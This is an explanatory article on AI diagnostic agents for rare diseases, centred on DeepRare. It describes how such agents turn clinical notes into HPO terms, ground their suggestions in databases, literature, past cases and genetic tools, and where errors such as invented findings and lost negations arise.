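# AI diagnostic agents for rare diseases: hallucination control, confidence scores and clinician oversight

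## Rare disease diagnosis and the AI systems built for it

An AI diagnostic agent for rare diseases is software that takes what doctors have recorded about a patient, searches databases and the medical literature for matches, and proposes a ranked list of diseases with reasons. It is built around a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and answers in ordinary language. It is called an agent because the LLM also chooses steps and calls other software before it answers. Zhao, Wu and colleagues built DeepRare, one of the most fully documented of these systems, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Xinhua Hospital. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025), later published in *Nature*, describes the system.

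LLMs sometimes hallucinate, stating as fact something that neither the patient's record nor any real source supports. Most doctors have never seen the disease in question, so they may have little experience to check such a statement against.

### Why the diagnosis is hard

A disease is considered rare if it affects no more than 1 in 2,000 people in a world region, under a working definition that the patient alliance Rare Diseases International developed with the World Health Organization. National thresholds differ somewhat. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, 2026) counted 6,527 such disorders in July 2025, 72% of them genetic, and cited an estimate that 85% affect fewer than one person in a million. At that frequency, a city of five million would have fewer than five patients with a given disease. This scarcity also limits diagnostic software, because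 there are too few patients to supply a model that needs hundreds of examples per disease.

The diseases also resemble one another. In *Phenotyping patients to characterize disorders and establish disease genes*, a talk drawing on 30 years at the disease catalogue OMIM, Hamosh (2026) said that faults in different genes can produce nearly identical diseases. For example, OMIM has 23 entries for Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a family of connective-tissue disorders. Hamosh also said that about 30% of disease genes cause more than one condition. Faults in the gene CFTR, for example, cause cystic fibrosis in some people and only hereditary pancreatitis in others. So a good description of the patient may only narrow the diagnosis to a family of diseases, and a suspicious gene may still be consistent with several conditions.

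OMIM adds about 250 new phenotypes a year, by Hamosh's count, so a DNA test that gave no answer a few years ago may give one today. Researchers re-examined 376 unsolved cases with OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model, and physicians eventually confirmed 18 diagnoses (OpenAI, 2026).

The typical patient with a rare disease waits much less time for a diagnosis than the average of five years or more usually given in papers on AI tools. In *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,507 diagnosed patients and relatives in 41 European countries. The mean time from first symptom to confirmed diagnosis was 4.7 years, close to the usual figure, but the median was about nine months, and a quarter of patients waited five years or more. Nearly all of the average delay came after the first contact with a doctor. The researchers recruited through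 patient organisations and social media, and this analysis left out people who still had no diagnosis, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The wait is far longer for some diseases. In *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, Batista, Valente and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 studies and found a mean delay of 25.7 years for hereditary haemorrhagic telangiectasia, a disorder of the blood vessels.

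### Findings, variants and disease catalogues

Software can compare patients with diseases only if both are described in the same terms. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) gives a standard name and code to each finding, or phenotype, which is any observable feature of the patient, such as a symptom, a sign or an abnormal laboratory value. It arranges these terms from general to specific, with "focal-onset seizure" below "seizure", so software can count a partial match when a patient's record and a disease description differ only in precision. Gargano, Matentzoglu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* that the project had annotated more than 8,100 rare diseases with HPO terms, and that almost all diagnostic tools in clinical genetics use them.

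A list of the HPO terms that apply to a patient still omits most of the detail Hamosh wants recorded. One of her slides is headed "HPO terms are not enough". For a patient with seizures, she wants to know their type, severity and treatment, and the age at which each feature began. She also wants the record to distinguish features that a doctor looked for and did not find from features that nobody checked.

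The other main input is genetic. Exome sequencing reads the protein-coding parts of a patient's DNA and lists the variants, the places where it differs from a reference sequence. The list can include more than 10,000 protein-coding variants, most of them harmless (Spichak, 2026, *AI Models Could Improve Diagnosis and Care for Rare Diseases*). Filters remove variants that are common in the population or unlikely to matter, but hundreds of candidates may remain (*The Monarch Initiative in 2019*). Sequencing has become cheap enough that the bottleneck is now working out which of the remaining variants, if any, explains the patient's findings.

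Two catalogues supply the names of the possible diagnoses. OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) covers human genes and genetic disorders in 28,147 entries, and it gives separate numbers to similar diseases with different genetic causes. Orphanet, which the French medical research institute INSERM maintains, starts with a disease's clinical features. Each entry has a permanent code, a preferred name, synonyms and a short definition. For example, ORPHA:2134 is atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, defined by anaemia, low platelets and acute kidney problems. Only 63% of Orphanet's disorders link to at least one OMIM disease number. This partly explains why published totals range from about 6,500 to more than 8,000 rare diseases. It also affects testing, because an answer of "Ehlers-Danlos syndrome" could count as correct at the level of the disease family but wrong at the level of the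 gene.

### Ranked lists and Recall@k

Doctors rarely jump from findings to a single disease. They draw up a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain what they see, and then order tests to shorten it. Diagnostic software produces the same kind of list, and researchers usually score it by Recall@k:

Recall@k = (cases with the correct disease among the first k suggestions) ÷ (all cases)

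Suppose a system handles ten patients whose diagnoses are known. It ranks the correct disease first for four of them, second or third for two, and fifth for one, and it misses it for the other three. Recall@1 is then 4/10, or 40%, Recall@3 is 60%, and Recall@5 is 70%.

Recall@1 does not assess a system's explanation. A system that reached the correct disease by relying on an invented symptom would score as well as one that reasoned properly, so a high Recall@1 is not by itself evidence that a system hallucinates little.

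### The tools before language models

Software for this task is older than LLMs. Exomiser, first released in 2014, takes a patient's genetic variants and HPO terms as input. It scores each variant on how rare it is and how likely it is to damage a protein, then on how well the known effects of the gene containing it match the patient's HPO terms. Those effects are drawn from human diseases, from animals with faults in the corresponding gene, and from proteins that interact with the gene's product.

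*An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* reports a test of Exomiser on 134 patients with rare retinal diseases and a known genetic cause. Exomiser ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases when it had the patients' findings as HPO terms, and in 3% without them. Retinal disease is a fairly narrow field, so the 74% probably would not carry over to patients with vaguer problems. The gap between the two figures is the more useful result because it shows how much the findings contribute. It also shows why they need to be right, since an error in the HPO terms directly affects the ranking of the genes.

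*Leveraging clinical intuition to improve accuracy of phenotype-driven prioritization* describes how LIRICAL uses likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each finding is in people with a disease than in people without it. PhenoBrain, from January 2025, uses an earlier type of language model to extract findings from hospital records, then ranks diseases with statistical and machine-learning methods. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* reports that PhenoBrain's first three suggestions included the correct disease in 51% of 1,936 test cases.

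These tools can be badly wrong, but they can fabricate little because they choose from a fixed catalogue and return names with scores. They cannot, for example, cite a paper that does not exist. However, they explain little, and those that rely on DNA data are of limited use at a first appointment, before anyone has ordered a test.

### What LLM agents add

An LLM can read a doctor's free-text notes, work with or without genetic data, and write out its reasons. But on its own it relies on what it learned in training, which is weakest for the rarest diseases. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) found that LLMs of that period were still less accurate than traditional diagnostic software. One response is to build agents, which let the LLM look things up and run the older tools itself, so that its answer depends on retrieved evidence. Researchers call this grounding.

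DeepRare has three layers. At the centre, an LLM (by default DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024) directs the work and stores what it gathers in an initially empty memory. Six specialised components surround it. One turns notes into HPO terms, another matches disease names to Orphanet or OMIM, and two more search the literature and a bank of past cases. The last two run existing diagnostic software, including PhenoBrain for findings and Exomiser for variants. The outer layer contains the sources, which are research articles, disease catalogues, the open web and 67,795 past cases. The central LLM drafts a list of diseases, searches for more evidence on each one, and discards those that fail the check. If none remain, it widens the search and begins again. The *Nature* version, *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), reports an average Recall@1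 of 57% from HPO terms alone.

DeepRare mainly serves patients already suspected of having a rare disease. *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (2026) describes Hygieia, an agent that first decides whether the disease is common or rare and then picks a diagnostic route. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) presents RaDaR, a single open model tailored to rare diseases. It has 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

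### Hallucinations and wrong rankings

Because these systems read and write ordinary language, they can fail in new ways. Four kinds of hallucination matter for diagnosis, and a system can also rank diseases wrongly without hallucinating. In the table, the example of a wrong ranking comes from DeepRare's recorded failures, and the other examples are illustrative.

| Error | Example | What it can cost the patient |
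|---|---|---|
| Invented patient finding | The notes record weak muscle tone; the system adds seizures. | Needless tests, and a list of diseases that fits somebody else |
| False claim about a disease or gene | "Faults in FBN1 cause cystic fibrosis." (The gene is CFTR.) | A wrong label, and wrong advice to relatives about their own risk |
| Invented or irrelevant source | A link leads to no real page, or to a paper on another disease. | Unearned trust in a weak suggestion, and so the wrong next test |
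| Explanation that the evidence does not support | "The positive antinuclear antibody confirms lupus." (Healthy people can have this antibody too.) | Wrong treatment, and an abandoned search for the real cause |
| Wrong ranking, without hallucination | The system proposes Cornelia de Lange syndrome for a patient with CTCF-related disorder, which looks much the same. | A wrong working diagnosis until a genetic test separates the two |

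In the Cornelia de Lange case, the findings are real and the proposed disease fits them. HPO terms alone cannot distinguish the two conditions, and an experienced specialist with the same list might well make the same mistake. Correcting it takes more information, usually a DNA test. A clinician can correct an invented finding by going back to the notes, but will do so only if something prompts them to.

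An unsupported explanation can be hard to tell from a wrong ranking. Zhao and colleagues describe DeepRare giving too much weight to a positive antinuclear antibody, which occurs in many conditions, and too little to a very low level of the enzyme alkaline phosphatase, which occurs in far fewer. Listing an autoimmune disease first as a result would be a ranking error. The system would also be making a false statement if it wrote that the antibody proves the disease.

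Three specialists classified 200 cases in which DeepRare's first five suggestions all missed the correct disease. They attributed 41% to poor weighing of findings, 38.5% to look-alike diseases, 15.5% to a related but different diagnosis, and 2.5% each to factual errors and misuse of retrieved evidence. The combined 5% for the last two categories is not a hallucination rate, because the sample contains only failures and cannot show how often a false statement accompanies a correct diagnosis. The cases also came from tests based on HPO terms, and none of the five categories covers findings that the software invented while reading notes.

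The harms in the table already occur in ordinary medicine, where human misdiagnosis is common. In the European survey, 73% of respondents reported at least one misdiagnosis, a term that here includes having symptoms dismissed or called psychological by doctors. Of those, 68% said it delayed appropriate care and 52% said it led to inappropriate care. Batista and colleagues collected cases of misdiagnosis. Patients with a narrowed windpipe took inhaled steroids for asthma they did not have. In a study of nine people with hereditary angioedema, which causes attacks of swelling, one had abdominal surgery and more than half stopped going to hospital because the tests kept finding nothing.

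A confident misdiagnosis can do the most lasting damage. Some patients with dopa-responsive dystonia, a treatable movement disorder, were first diagnosed with cerebral palsy and had surgery for it. They waited even longer than other patients for the right diagnosis, and the later it came, the less likely treatment was to clear their motor symptoms completely.

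## Turning clinical notes into standard findings

DeepRare diagnoses from a list of HPO terms, which it must first produce if a doctor supplies free text. The literature search, the search of past cases, PhenoBrain and Exomiser all use this list. A single false term can therefore bring back the wrong articles, past cases and genes, and make the wrong disease appear more probable. These results can look like independent evidence even though they all come from the same mistake.

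A false term does more harm when the list is short. DeepRare's test patients from Xinhua Hospital had four HPO terms each on average, so one false term would be about a quarter of the tools' information about such a patient. Zhao and colleagues also give the central LLM the original note, because a list of terms loses timing and context. This partly guards against false terms, since the LLM may detect that the note and the list disagree, but tools such as PhenoBrain receive only the terms.

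### From free text to an HPO term

DeepRare makes the list in three stages. First, an LLM extracts findings from the note, with instructions to include those "about this patient only". Second, the LLM rewrites each Chinese or English finding as a standard English concept, such as "Hyperpigmentation of the skin" for "dark complexion". The prompt for this stage also rules out findings that are not in its input. Third, BioLORD, a text encoder, turns each rewritten phrase into a long list of numbers, compares it with the name of every HPO term and picks the closest.

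The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. Each list of numbers is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cosine similarity (a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The encoder's training gives phrases with similar meanings similar directions, so "near-sighted" should score high against "Myopia" even though they share no words. If the best score is below 0.8, DeepRare drops the finding.

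LLMs often make up HPO codes when they write them directly. *Enhancing the Accuracy of Human Phenotype Ontology Identification* reports a small test in which ChatGPT-4o, a 2024 model, used 117 HPO terms to describe 27 photographs of patients. Of these terms, 67 had the wrong code, and 40 could not be found on the HPO website.

Newer models still invent codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on coding hospital discharge summaries in SNOMED CT, another clinical vocabulary. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the required edition. When they were given five real candidates for each phrase to choose from, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. But the models still found only about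 a quarter of the concepts in the reference annotations. The researchers work for a company with a competing product, which they used to help annotate the notes, so the accuracy figures are biased in that product's favour. This bias does not affect the count of non-existent codes, because anyone can look a code up.

DeepRare's encoder also removes invented codes, since it returns only terms from the HPO list. A returned term can still be the wrong one, or describe a finding the patient does not have.

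### An illustration

Suppose a doctor writes, "Girl, 3. Floppy since birth. Repeated low blood sugar. No seizures. Brother is deaf. Hair like steel wool." This note and the outputs and similarity scores below are invented for illustration.

| Words in the note | After the two prompts | Nearest HPO term | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy since birth | neonatal hypotonia | Neonatal hypotonia | 1.00 | True finding kept |
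| Repeated low blood sugar | hypoglycemia | Hypoglycemia | 1.00 | Kept, but "repeated" is lost |
| No seizures | seizures | Seizure | 0.97 | False finding kept |
| Brother is deaf | nothing | none | none | Correctly left out |
| Hair like steel wool | steel-wool hair | Woolly hair | 0.76 | True finding dropped |

The false finding enters at the first prompt, where the LLM drops the word "no". That prompt has an instruction about other people's findings, which covers the deaf brother, but none about negation. A good LLM will often get "no seizures" right anyway. If it doesn't, the next two stages will not catch the error. The second prompt forbids adding findings that are not in its input, but by then the input contains "seizures". BioLORD then gives a high score because "seizures" is very close to "Seizure".

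BioLORD doesn't receive the note, and its score only compares two phrases, so the score would be just as high for a child who has seizures every day. A match to a real HPO term shows that the vocabulary includes a term for the phrase, but doesn't show whether the patient has the finding. In this example, only the central LLM, which has the original note, or a clinician making corrections could still remove seizures from the list.

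### How often DeepRare's lists are wrong

Zhao and colleagues tested the extraction step on 366 clinical records. Five specialists first listed the findings by hand. Five physicians then judged the output of three methods against those lists, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each output. All three methods used the LLM DeepSeek-V3.

| Method | Incorrect | Correct | Better than the reference |
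|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 58.4% | 30.8% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with retrieved lists of HPO terms | 30.8% | 52.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepRare's method | 13.1% | 67.4% | 19.3% |

Each label applies to the whole output for a record, so 13.1% is the share of records (about one in eight) whose list a physician judged incorrect, not the share of false terms. Because the LLM was the same throughout, the large drop from 58.4% is good evidence that the added steps help. The physicians also preferred DeepRare's list to the specialists' own in nearly a fifth of records, so the human lists were far from perfect. But the developers ran this test themselves with one 2024 model, and the rates could be quite different at another hospital.

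The team found three main types of error in DeepRare's output. The first was a similar but wrong term, such as "stereotyped behavior" for "stereotyped speech". The second was an unsupported inference. The LLM inferred "sepsis", a life-threatening response to infection, from "autoinflammatory syndrome", although autoinflammatory diseases cause inflammation without infection. This invented patient finding could send the search towards the wrong group of immune diseases. The third was a lost qualifier, as when "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" became "hypoglycemia; seizures". Losing "recurrent" matters because many newborns have a single episode of low blood sugar, while repeated episodes are a much stronger sign of a metabolic or hormonal disease.

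Forbidding all inference would not solve the second problem, because notes often express findings indirectly. In *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested their system, RARE-PHENIX, on 16,357 real notes from 143 patients. Of the 271 missed findings they reviewed, only 3% were clearly documented in the notes. Most of the others were expressed in different words, such as "both feet appear to be small" for the HPO term "Short foot", and some were not in the notes at all.

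Laboratory results also need interpretation, since a doctor may write down a number without naming the abnormality. *RDMA* (2025) describes a system that uses two prompts for this. The LLM names the finding that a result implies in response to the first, and accepts that finding in response to the second only if the clinical connection is direct and unambiguous. A check like this might have prevented the jump to sepsis, though it also relies on an LLM's judgement.

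Extraction can also fail by returning nothing usable. When Zhao and colleagues assembled their hospital test sets, they removed records as incomplete if they could not correctly extract findings that matched HPO. This removed 8,278 of 14,098 rare-disease cases at Xinhua. DeepRare's accuracy on Xinhua patients was therefore measured only on the minority of cases whose notes were good enough for extraction to work.

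### Findings the patient does not have

Negation can also cause errors, although it was not among the three main error types in DeepRare's test. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) ran a compressed version of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 750 published case reports. In 26 instances, a symptom that the software had marked as denied became a positive HPO term. "Denied hemoptysis" became "Hemoptysis", which means coughing up blood, and "denied pain" became "Pain insensitivity". The LLM had marked the denial correctly, but the software introduced the error when it matched the phrase to an HPO term. So even if an LLM reads negation perfectly, the software still has to store "absent" separately from the symptom's name and keep it there.

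The opposite error occurs too. In one of Singh's cases, a woman with sarcoidosis, the LLM listed seven symptoms as absent, although the case report had not ruled out six of them. The scoring formula penalised diseases for expected symptoms that were marked absent, so sarcoidosis received a slightly negative score and came last in that ranking. Its score became positive once a researcher deleted those six symptoms. Software can therefore do harm by guessing whether a finding was ruled out or never checked, which is the distinction Hamosh wants recorded.

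Notes also mention findings that are neither present nor denied. A doctor may warn that a drug could cause diarrhoea, or describe a problem that ended years ago. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) describes a system that gives two LLMs explicit rules for handling negated findings, historical findings, anticipated findings and template text. Its remaining errors were concentrated in cases near the threshold for counting a symptom as present. The developers therefore recommend that a clinician review any positive result before it is used for an individual patient.

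Mentions of relatives are a particular problem in this field because notes on genetic diseases contain a lot of family history. *An integrated approach for rare disease detection and classification* describes a Spanish paediatric record which mentioned that the mother had lost an earlier pregnancy in which the fetus had tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect. All the models, including a version of Llama 3 trained for the task, wrongly labelled the record with a rare disease.

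One remedy is to record which person each finding describes. In *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test of question answering on hospital records, this raised a Claude Opus model's accuracy on family-history questions from 63.3% to 73.3%, without lowering its accuracy on questions about negation. More than a quarter of the family-history answers were still wrong.

*Overview of CHIP 2026 Shared Task 1* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of attribution, a competition on published articles that often describe several patients. The competition scored entries by F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted terms that are correct) and recall (the share of correct terms that the system extracts) into one number between 0 and 1. On 100 test articles with 244 patients, the winning team scored 0.83 for finding HPO terms in an article but 0.71 for assigning terms to the right patient.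 A leading model reading a hospital note would probably do better, because the competition limited each model to 10 billion parameters and a hospital note usually concerns one patient.

### Where to set the similarity threshold

A strict threshold discards true findings, such as the steel-wool hair in the illustration, when a doctor describes them in unusual words or HPO has no close name for them. This is a serious loss in rare diseases, where an unusual finding may be the one that narrows the list of possible diagnoses. With a threshold of 0.7, DeepRare would keep the steel-wool hair but record it as "Woolly hair", which means tightly curled hair and suggests different diseases.

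Moving the threshold cannot fix every error, because a wrong term sometimes scores higher than the right one. *A simplified retriever to improve accuracy of phenotype normalizations* gives examples from BioBERT, an older encoder. "Bilateral foot drop", a weakness in lifting the front of both feet, scored 0.94 against "Bilateral clubfoot", a deformity, and 0.93 against the correct term, "Foot drop". Any threshold that excluded "Bilateral clubfoot" would also exclude "Foot drop". "Hand weakness" scored 0.97 against "Shoulder weakness". BioLORD is a better encoder and its scores are on a different scale, so these numbers do not show that DeepRare would make the same mistakes at a threshold of 0.8. But DeepRare also takes the top match automatically, so it could make the same kind of error.

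The usual remedy is to retrieve several close terms and let an LLM choose among them. In the foot-drop example, even the old GPT-3.5-Turbo chose correctly. *Improving Automated Deep Phenotyping Through Large Language Models Using Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Garcia, Westerfield, Yelemali and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAG-HPO, which searches 54,000 phrases linked to HPO codes and gives the LLM the 20 closest to each finding.

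RARE-PHENIX retrieves ten terms and lets the LLM answer "none". With Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, this step raised precision from 0.25 to 0.43 and left recall at about 0.7. Shyr and colleagues compared the system's output with the findings clinicians had selected as relevant, so a true but unhelpful finding such as nausea counted as an error. The 57% of terms counted as errors were therefore not necessarily invented.

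*OntologyAligner* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent figures, from a test of matching on 13,390 phrases. Choosing the nearest term was right 80.8% of the time, and the full method, in which an LLM re-ranks the candidates, was right 86.7% of the time. Swapping one 2026 model for another made little difference, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 88.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 87.7% on a smaller sample. The wording of the phrase mattered much more. The full method was almost always right when the phrase matched an HPO name or synonym word for word, but only 58% of the time when the two shared no words. The phrases had already been extracted from the notes, so these figures do not cover errors of negation or attribution.

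These results suggest replacing DeepRare's fixed cut-off with a looser search and an LLM that can reject every candidate. This change would probably save some of the unusual findings that a threshold of 0.8 discards, but it would also let in some wrong terms, because even the 2026 models often choose the wrong term when the wording is unfamiliar.

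## Grounding the diagnosis in databases, literature, past cases and genetic tools

DeepRare queries outside sources in two rounds, first with the patient's HPO terms and then with the names of candidate diseases that its central LLM has identified from the first-round results.

Each source can prevent a different kind of false statement.

| Source | What goes in | What comes out | Hallucination it can prevent |
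|---|---|---|---|
| Web and literature search | HPO terms, later the candidate diseases | Summaries of pages and articles | False claims about a disease; invented sources |
| Disease catalogues | HPO terms, later the candidate diseases | Definitions, typical findings, genes | False claims about a disease or gene |
| Case search | HPO terms | Similar past patients and their diagnoses | False claims about how a disease looks in practice |
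| PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder | HPO terms | Five diseases from each | Invented diseases |
| Exomiser | HPO terms and the patient's variants | Ranked genes with scores | Invented variants; false links between gene and disease |
| Disease-name matching | A name that the LLM wrote | The closest catalogue name, or nothing | Invented diseases |

None of these sources checks the HPO terms against the patient's notes, so none can catch an error from the extraction step.

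### Web pages, articles and catalogues

DeepRare searches the general web with Bing, falling back to Google and then DuckDuckGo if a search engine fails, and takes the top five pages. It also searches PubMed and Crossref for research articles, Wikipedia and MedlinePlus (a US government health site) for background, and its own copies of OMIM, Orphanet and HPO.

A small LLM, GPT-4o-mini by default, summarises each page and is prompted to reject any that is not about medicine. Zhao and colleagues describe this as filtering for relevance, but an outdated article, a poor health website and a good paper on the wrong disease would all pass, because they are all medical. The central LLM then has to judge the quality of the pages that pass mostly from the small LLM's summaries.

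The catalogues are more dependable because specialists maintain them. The web version of DeepRare updates its OMIM data weekly and its Orphanet data monthly, so it can find diseases described after the LLM's training ended. Without the catalogues, the LLM would probably miss such a disease or make up its features.

### Similar past patients

A case search can show how a disease looked in an actual patient, which may differ from the typical description in a catalogue. Of the cases in DeepRare's bank, 49,685 come from published literature, 13,265 from public datasets and 4,845 from Xinhua Hospital. DeepRare stores each case as a list of HPO terms.

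To search the bank, DeepRare uses an OpenAI embedding model to turn the new patient's whole list into a vector, then picks the 50 stored cases with the highest cosine similarity. This is fast because DeepRare computed the stored vectors in advance. MedCPT, a model trained on PubMed search logs, then compares the new list with each of the 50 and re-ranks them. This comparison is more accurate but slower, so it makes sense to run it on only 50 cases. Finally, an LLM reads the new patient's list together with a stored patient's and answers yes or no to whether the two probably have the same disease.

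The embedding search returns 50 cases even if nobody in the bank has the patient's disease, so a lot depends on the yes-or-no check, which can fail. In one recorded failure, a newborn had died with too much ammonia in the blood, and DeepRare cited three similar patients, who had propionic acidaemia, maple syrup urine disease and methylmalonic acidaemia. None of them had the newborn's disease, a deficiency of the enzyme carbamoyl-phosphate synthetase 1.

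### Older programs and genetic data

Like PhenoBrain, PubCaseFinder chooses from a fixed list of diseases, which it ranks by matching HPO terms to case reports in PubMed. Across seven public datasets, PhenoBrain ranked the correct disease first in an average of only 27% of cases, and PubCaseFinder in 23%.

DeepRare also asks an LLM to suggest five diagnoses from the HPO terms alone and stores them beside the programs' results. These suggestions come from the model's memory, so they don't ground the diagnosis. In the newborn's case, DeepRare still used its own early guess as evidence for its first choice, ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, citing "LLM-generated diagnoses" in its reference list.

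Exomiser provides firmer evidence because it analyzes the patient's variants. DeepRare sets it to remove variants that are common in the population, lie outside the protein-coding and splice-site regions, or do not fit a plausible pattern of inheritance. The central LLM receives the top-ranked genes with their scores, associated diseases and any assessment of the variant in ClinVar, a public database of variant interpretations. The LLM can then reorder the genes.

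DeepRare sometimes corrects Exomiser's ranking. For a patient with poor vision and an abnormal retina, Exomiser ranked a blood disorder first and did not include optic atrophy 1 in its top five. DeepRare correctly ranked optic atrophy 1 first because the patient had a damaging variant in the gene OPA1. For a child with a small head and delayed development, both tools ranked Kleefstra syndrome 2 first. The correct diagnosis, Coffin-Siris syndrome 4, was third on DeepRare's list.

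In 168 Xinhua patients with sequencing data, DeepRare's Recall@1 rose from 39.9% with HPO terms alone to 69.1% when variants were added. Exomiser alone reached 55.9%. The gap was smaller at Hunan Children's Hospital, where DeepRare reached 63.6% and Exomiser 58.0%. Exomiser, which cannot write a false explanation, therefore achieves most of DeepRare's accuracy on sequenced patients, although the LLM does improve accuracy somewhat.

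### Matching disease names to a catalogue

LLMs write disease names in their own words, so DeepRare has to match them to names in Orphanet or OMIM before it can look them up. It does this with BioLORD and a threshold of 0.8, as it does for HPO terms. If no name reaches the threshold, it discards the disease.

This should remove an invented disease whose name is unlike any real one. An invented subtype is harder to catch. "Cornelia de Lange syndrome 40" does not exist but would probably score above 0.8 against one of the real numbered subtypes, and DeepRare would continue with that subtype. The threshold can also discard a correct diagnosis if the disease is too new to be in the catalogues or if the LLM used a name that they do not list. As with HPO terms, a match shows only that the name is real.

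### Knowledge graphs

Embedding search finds text that resembles the query, which is risky for genes and variants. KCNQ2 and KCNQ3, for example, are different genes whose names differ by one character. A knowledge graph avoids this problem by storing each disease, gene or finding as a node and each known relationship as a link, so software can go to one exact node and follow its links.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rare-disease records and then connected to such a graph. The graph's nodes are diseases, 16,694 findings, 5,186 genes and 635,439 variants. Its links come from HPO, OMIM, Orphanet, ClinVar and the Human Gene Mutation Database (HGMD), a collection of published disease-causing variants.

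Suppose a child has developmental delay, seizures, intellectual disability and a variant in KCNQ2. Yang and colleagues point out that two genetic brain diseases, KCNQ2-related and STXBP1-related encephalopathy, share all three findings. The search would go as follows:

1. The software converts each item to its standard identifier, such as HP:0001250 for seizures.
2. It writes a query in Cypher, the graph database's query language. From the variant, the query follows a link to KCNQ2 and another to KCNQ2-related encephalopathy. From the findings, it reaches a long list of diseases that includes both encephalopathies.
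3. It filters and ranks that long list by information content, a measure of how specific a finding is.
4. It gives the LLM the relevant piece of the network as structured text.

The usual formula for the information content of a finding t is

IC(t) = −log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of diseases that have the finding. Seizures occur in a great many diseases, so their information content is low. A Kayser-Fleischer ring, a copper-coloured ring in the eye that is typical of Wilson disease, has a high one. The child's three findings are all common and cannot separate the two encephalopathies. The variant can, because its links lead to one of them and not the other.

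Yang and colleagues measured Recall@1 with and without the graph, using 147 patients from their own hospital and 5,213 published cases from Phenopacket Store, a public collection.

| Input | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital patients: notes only | 31.2% | 33.2% |
| Hospital patients: variants only | 47.7% | 55.7% |
| Hospital patients: notes and variants | 57.5% | 77.0% |
| Published cases: findings only | 21.0% | 41.4% |
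| Published cases: variants only | 47.9% | 61.5% |
| Published cases: findings and variants | 55.0% | 73.4% |

The graph made almost no difference when the model had only hospital notes, but it nearly doubled accuracy on published cases described by HPO terms. One likely reason is that HPO terms correspond directly to nodes in the graph, while notes must first go through the error-prone extraction step. The result for notes is not settled, however, because the graph raised Recall@1 from 47.3% to 58.2% on another 110 hospital records, which covered just 12 diseases.

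The gains with variants are large, but the task was easier than a real analysis of sequencing data. The hospital patients' variants had already been filtered for likely causes, so the model did not have to find the causal variant among hundreds. HGMD collects variants from the literature, so for the published cases, the graph could already link a test patient's own variant to the diagnosis. The 77.0% on hospital patients is less likely to be affected by this and is probably the better guide, though it comes from a small group.

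Yang and colleagues also credit the graph with reducing hallucinations. When they compared results with and without it, they counted correct diagnoses, not false statements, so their evidence for that claim is only indirect.

In a smaller study, *A Multi-granularity Concept Sparse Activation and Hierarchical Knowledge Graph Fusion Framework*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a graph with three layers, for disease categories, clinical features and individual instances. They report that it raised accuracy by 0.12, to a peak of 0.89, on rare-disease questions from the BioASQ test. Answering a question about a named disease is easier than diagnosing a patient, because the name identifies which part of the graph to search.

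### What each part of DeepRare contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested DeepRare with some of its parts switched off. In the table below, "tools" means web and literature search and the older diagnostic programs, and "self-review" means the step in which the LLM rechecks its draft. The first four rows use GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the last uses DeepSeek-V3. All figures are Recall@1.

| Test set | Cases | LLM alone | With case search | With tools and self-review | Full system |
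|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME (published cases) | 40 | 2.5% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 72.5% |
| RAMEDIS (metabolic diseases, uploaded by researchers) | 624 | 35.5% | 70.0% | 36.9% | 73.2% |
| LIRICAL (published cases) | 370 | 31.1% | 41.4% | 39.5% | 51.6% |
| HMS (a German outpatient clinic) | 88 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Xinhua patients whose diseases are absent from the case bank | 153 | 26.1% | 30.7% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

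The MME result shows the most dramatic improvement but is the least informative, because much of the improvement reflects how badly GPT-4o happened to do on this small set. GPT-4o alone got one of the 40 cases right, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, got 14 right without any retrieval.

RAMEDIS is large enough for its results to deserve more weight. Case search doubled Recall@1 there. Without case search, the tools and self-review barely changed Recall@1 and lowered Recall@5 from 61.1% to 55.4%. Suggestions from the older programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, may have pushed correct diseases out of the first five. PhenoBrain ranked the correct disease first in only 21% of RAMEDIS cases and PubCaseFinder in 26%, both less often than GPT-4o did by itself.

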